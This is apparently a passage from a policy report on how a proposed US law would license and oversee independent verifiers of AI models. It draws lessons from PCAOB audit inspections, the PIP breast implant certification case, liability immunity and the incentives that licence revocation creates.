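The bill does not address how often IVOs' assessments are wrong. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on IVOs would have to cover matters such as their capacity and barriers to new firms, but not their error rates.

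American accounting has had such a measure for years. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The board's most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026) lists the latest results.

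| Firm | Deficient audits, 2024 inspections | Deficient audits, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Ernst & Young | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO USA | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

The combined rate for the four largest firms was 12 per cent in 2020, rose to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent and later 8 per cent. The rate is higher at smaller firms, and the PCAOB put it at 39 per cent across all inspected firms in 2024. Among auditors of brokerage firms it was 66 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

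Inspectors choose audits largely by risk (Thomson Reuters, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*), so these figures come from a sample with more difficult cases than usual. The PCAOB (2026) adds in its report on Deloitte that an audit can lack evidence even if the accounts are correct. The figures therefore don't mean that 39 per cent of company accounts are wrong. Still, more than 20 years after inspections began, registered professionals often sign opinions they can't support. AI auditors will have less experience and less settled methods.

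### When the inspector changes

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest improvement in the big firms' inspection results. He calculates that their rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent in 2025 if the earlier trend had continued, but it was 8 per cent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains its latest fall at 1 in 6,000. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

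Over the same period, the House of Representatives passed a provision to abolish the audit regulator, the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one member of the board. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines halved to about $17.6 million. Nearly all the fines date from before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 cases about audit work before she left and five afterwards.

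Kramer suspects that the new board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Firms can challenge a draft report in confidence, so the public can't see what changed. The board's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. He admits he is speculating. His calculation shows that luck is an unlikely explanation, but not whether inspectors were more lenient, audits were better or inspectors picked different audits to review.

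Canadian inspections provide some evidence for comparison. The Canadian regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34 per cent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025. These figures are consistent with a real improvement up to 2024 but show no similar improvement in 2025. They can't settle whether American audits improved, because CPAB inspects different audits by different criteria. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's own staff report of October 2026 found continued improvement across a broad range of firms. That report can't settle the question either, because the PCAOB is the regulator whose strictness is in doubt.

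The PCAOB can still give firms a reason to fix faults quickly. If a firm doesn't fix certain faults in its quality controls within 12 months, the board publishes its criticisms of them, as it did on 1 September for two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The board also plans to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems rather than on faults in individual audits. That could reveal why mistakes recur, but it would make error rates harder to compare over time. Inspectors of AI verifiers should keep checking individual files, because a firm with excellent written procedures can still make basic mistakes, such as forgetting to count the transcripts.

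A new AI overseer could avoid some of Kramer's doubts from the start by picking part of each year's sample at random and judging that part by the same criteria every year. It could also publish how many findings its inspectors proposed but its board dropped. A sudden fall in a verifier's error rate would then be much easier to interpret.

### The company that certified PIP's implants

Europe's experience with breast implants shows what happens when injured people have to hold a verifier to account themselves. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants around the world for almost two decades. It closed in 2010, after investigators discovered that it had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified that PIP's implants met EU safety rules. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, a private organization that a national authority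 designates to certify products and that the manufacturer pays.

TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect PIP's manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). European courts took more than a decade to decide what TÜV should have done.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A French court finds TÜV liable and orders it to pay millions of euros |
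| July 2015 | An appeals court clears TÜV, so hundreds of women have to repay damages |
| February 2017 | The EU's Court of Justice rules that a notified body has no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that a device may break the rules |
| October 2018 | France's highest court throws out the 2015 ruling and orders a new hearing |
| February 2021 | An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence orders TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women |
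| May 2023 | France's highest court issues four decisions after appeals courts had reached very different results |
| January and June 2024 | The same court accepts that the certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise inspections, or inspections that the facts called for |

Reuters reported the 2018 ruling, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the conflict between the appeals courts. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) summarize the 2024 rulings in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

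DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges in Aix found TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorized supplier and the number of implants PIP had made. TÜV had called the fraud "undetectable" in 2018, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Comparing gel purchases with implant output is the same kind of check as comparing Larkspur's computing bill with the runs in its log. It requires no special knowledge of silicone, and PIP couldn't have passed it just by keeping tidy production records.

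The prospect of lawsuits didn't make TÜV do that check, perhaps because nobody had established that it was part of the job. EU rules now require notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. A law on AI audits could likewise list the comparisons every auditor must make. Injured people could then show that an auditor had skipped a required comparison, without spending ten years in litigation to establish that it was required.

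### Losing the licence, but not a lawsuit

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from nearly all such lawsuits. If a licensed IVO assessed a model that later caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO over the losses unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. Anyone who did sue would need clear and convincing evidence, and couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. By law, an IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

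A company that lost $1 billion in property could therefore recover nothing from the IVO if nobody was hurt. An IVO that carelessly overlooked a mismatch like the one in PIP's purchases would also avoid liability, because carelessness isn't wilful.

IVOs have good reason to need some protection from liability. Claims after a catastrophe could bankrupt any small IVO, and few insurers would cover the risk, so full liability might leave developers with nobody to hire. But near-total immunity blocks lawsuits by the people with the strongest reason to expose bad work. Congress could make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to a limit, such as three times their yearly fee. An IVO that charged $10 million a year would risk $30 million, which it could probably insure.

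The bill also forbids IVOs to knowingly mislead in their reports, but the fines in its section on verification apply only to developers. This leaves the licence as the main threat. The Under Secretary must revoke it on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
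- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its obligations under the section on verification;
- models it verified fail the bill's safety benchmark, unless it had warned of the problem.

Fathom supports the bill partly for this reason. It argues that verifiers should compete, improve their methods and lose their licences when their work doesn't hold up in practice. The bill would judge IVOs on results, which is rare in auditing. But compulsory revocation may be too severe to use. Suppose three IVOs hold licences and one misses a dangerous fault. If the Under Secretary revokes its licence, its clients must move to the other two, which may be full or have conflicts of interest. An official who foresaw this might avoid making the finding that requires revocation. Accounting has the same difficulty, because Andersen's collapse left four very large firms, which now audit companies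 worth about 80 per cent of the American stock market.

The Under Secretary's regulations could add milder penalties for lesser failures. It would be better if the act itself allowed a fine, a ban on new clients or a period under supervision when revocation would do more harm than good.

### The temptation to warn about everything

To keep its licence after a verified model fails, an IVO would have to prove that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This rule would protect an IVO whose good advice a developer ignored. It would also give every IVO a reason to warn about as much as possible.

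Suppose Larkspur has grown large enough to need an IVO, and the IVO's licence is worth $30 million to it. Each warning costs the IVO about $60,000 in staff time and lost goodwill. If an unreported weakness has a probability p of costing the IVO its licence, silence costs p × $30 million on average, so a warning is worth its cost whenever p is above 0.2 per cent (60,000 ÷ 30,000,000). The IVO finds three serious weaknesses, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to failure, and 57 minor ones at 0.3 per cent each, so it has a financial reason to report all 60. Larkspur then has 14 days to describe its response to 60 recommendations, and officials have to work out which three are serious.

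The bill limits vague warnings, since one like "containment could be stronger" doesn't specify an adequate fix. But this pushes the IVO to recommend the strictest fix it can think of. An expensive fix protects the IVO especially well, because if Larkspur refuses to pay for it and a failure follows, the failure looks like Larkspur's fault.

Commercial pressure works the other way, because Larkspur can hire a different IVO next time. The two pressures together won't necessarily produce accurate reports, since an IVO could satisfy both by writing a favorable summary for the client and putting 50 pages of warnings at the back.

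False alarms can also do damage. An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model by emergency order.

A better rule would make IVOs rank their warnings and state which ones the developer must deal with before release. A second IVO could then try to reproduce a random sample of the warnings. If it confirmed nine of ten urgent warnings from one IVO but only two of ten from another, officials would know whose warnings to read first. They could publish these rates alongside the number of serious faults each IVO had missed, so that an IVO couldn't improve its record just by warning more often.

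The revocation clause would also give an IVO a reason to keep quiet about its own mistakes. An IVO must file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But if the finding was wrong because of the IVO's own poor work, the exception wouldn't protect it, since the failure wouldn't be entirely the developer's. The Under Secretary should be able to spare the licence of an IVO that reports its own error promptly, and to treat concealment much more harshly.

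### Who could oversee AI verifiers

An overseer needs the skill to judge a hacking test, the legal power to inspect a verifier's files, and independence from the companies and the government in power. No existing body clearly has all three.

| Body | Relevant skill | Power over private verifiers | Interests of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests frontier models | None | Belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry |
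| US state agencies | Emergency planning, financial regulation, law enforcement | Connecticut can approve IVOs in a pilot; Illinois licenses no auditors | Jobs and taxes from AI companies |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can bring in outside experts, but doesn't license the evaluators that developers hire | Wants Europe's own AI industry to grow |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and has investigated its own incident | None | Needs developers' cooperation; its government wants AI investment |

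DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier congressional draft in which CAISI's director would have licensed and overseen IVOs. The July bill gave the job to the new Under Secretary instead. One argument for this separation is that if CAISI tested a model itself and then judged an IVO's assessment of the same model, it might mistake a disagreement with its own results for an error.

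The Under Secretary would have the legal power but might lack independence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill's definition of the post mentions neither a fixed term nor Senate approval. The department might want to speed up a favoured company's release or punish a company it disliked. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the merits of those decisions, an IVO about to give Anthropic a good report might worry about its own licence.

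A fixed term, published reasons for every revocation, and a right for the IVO to appeal to a court would help. Formal protections have limits, however. The PCAOB is legally separate from the government, but the SEC could still replace its board and cut its budget.

State agencies are less exposed to federal politics, but they would have to hire most of the expertise. If Illinois had a second firm re-examine part of each audit, a few competent staff could compare the results and publish the differences. The UK institute already has the technical skill, so it could re-examine a sample of American IVOs' work by agreement, and CAISI could do the same for British evaluators. American developers might refuse to show a foreign government their most sensitive records, so the two institutes could begin with the planted cases, which contain no company's secrets, and publish how many each verifier missed.
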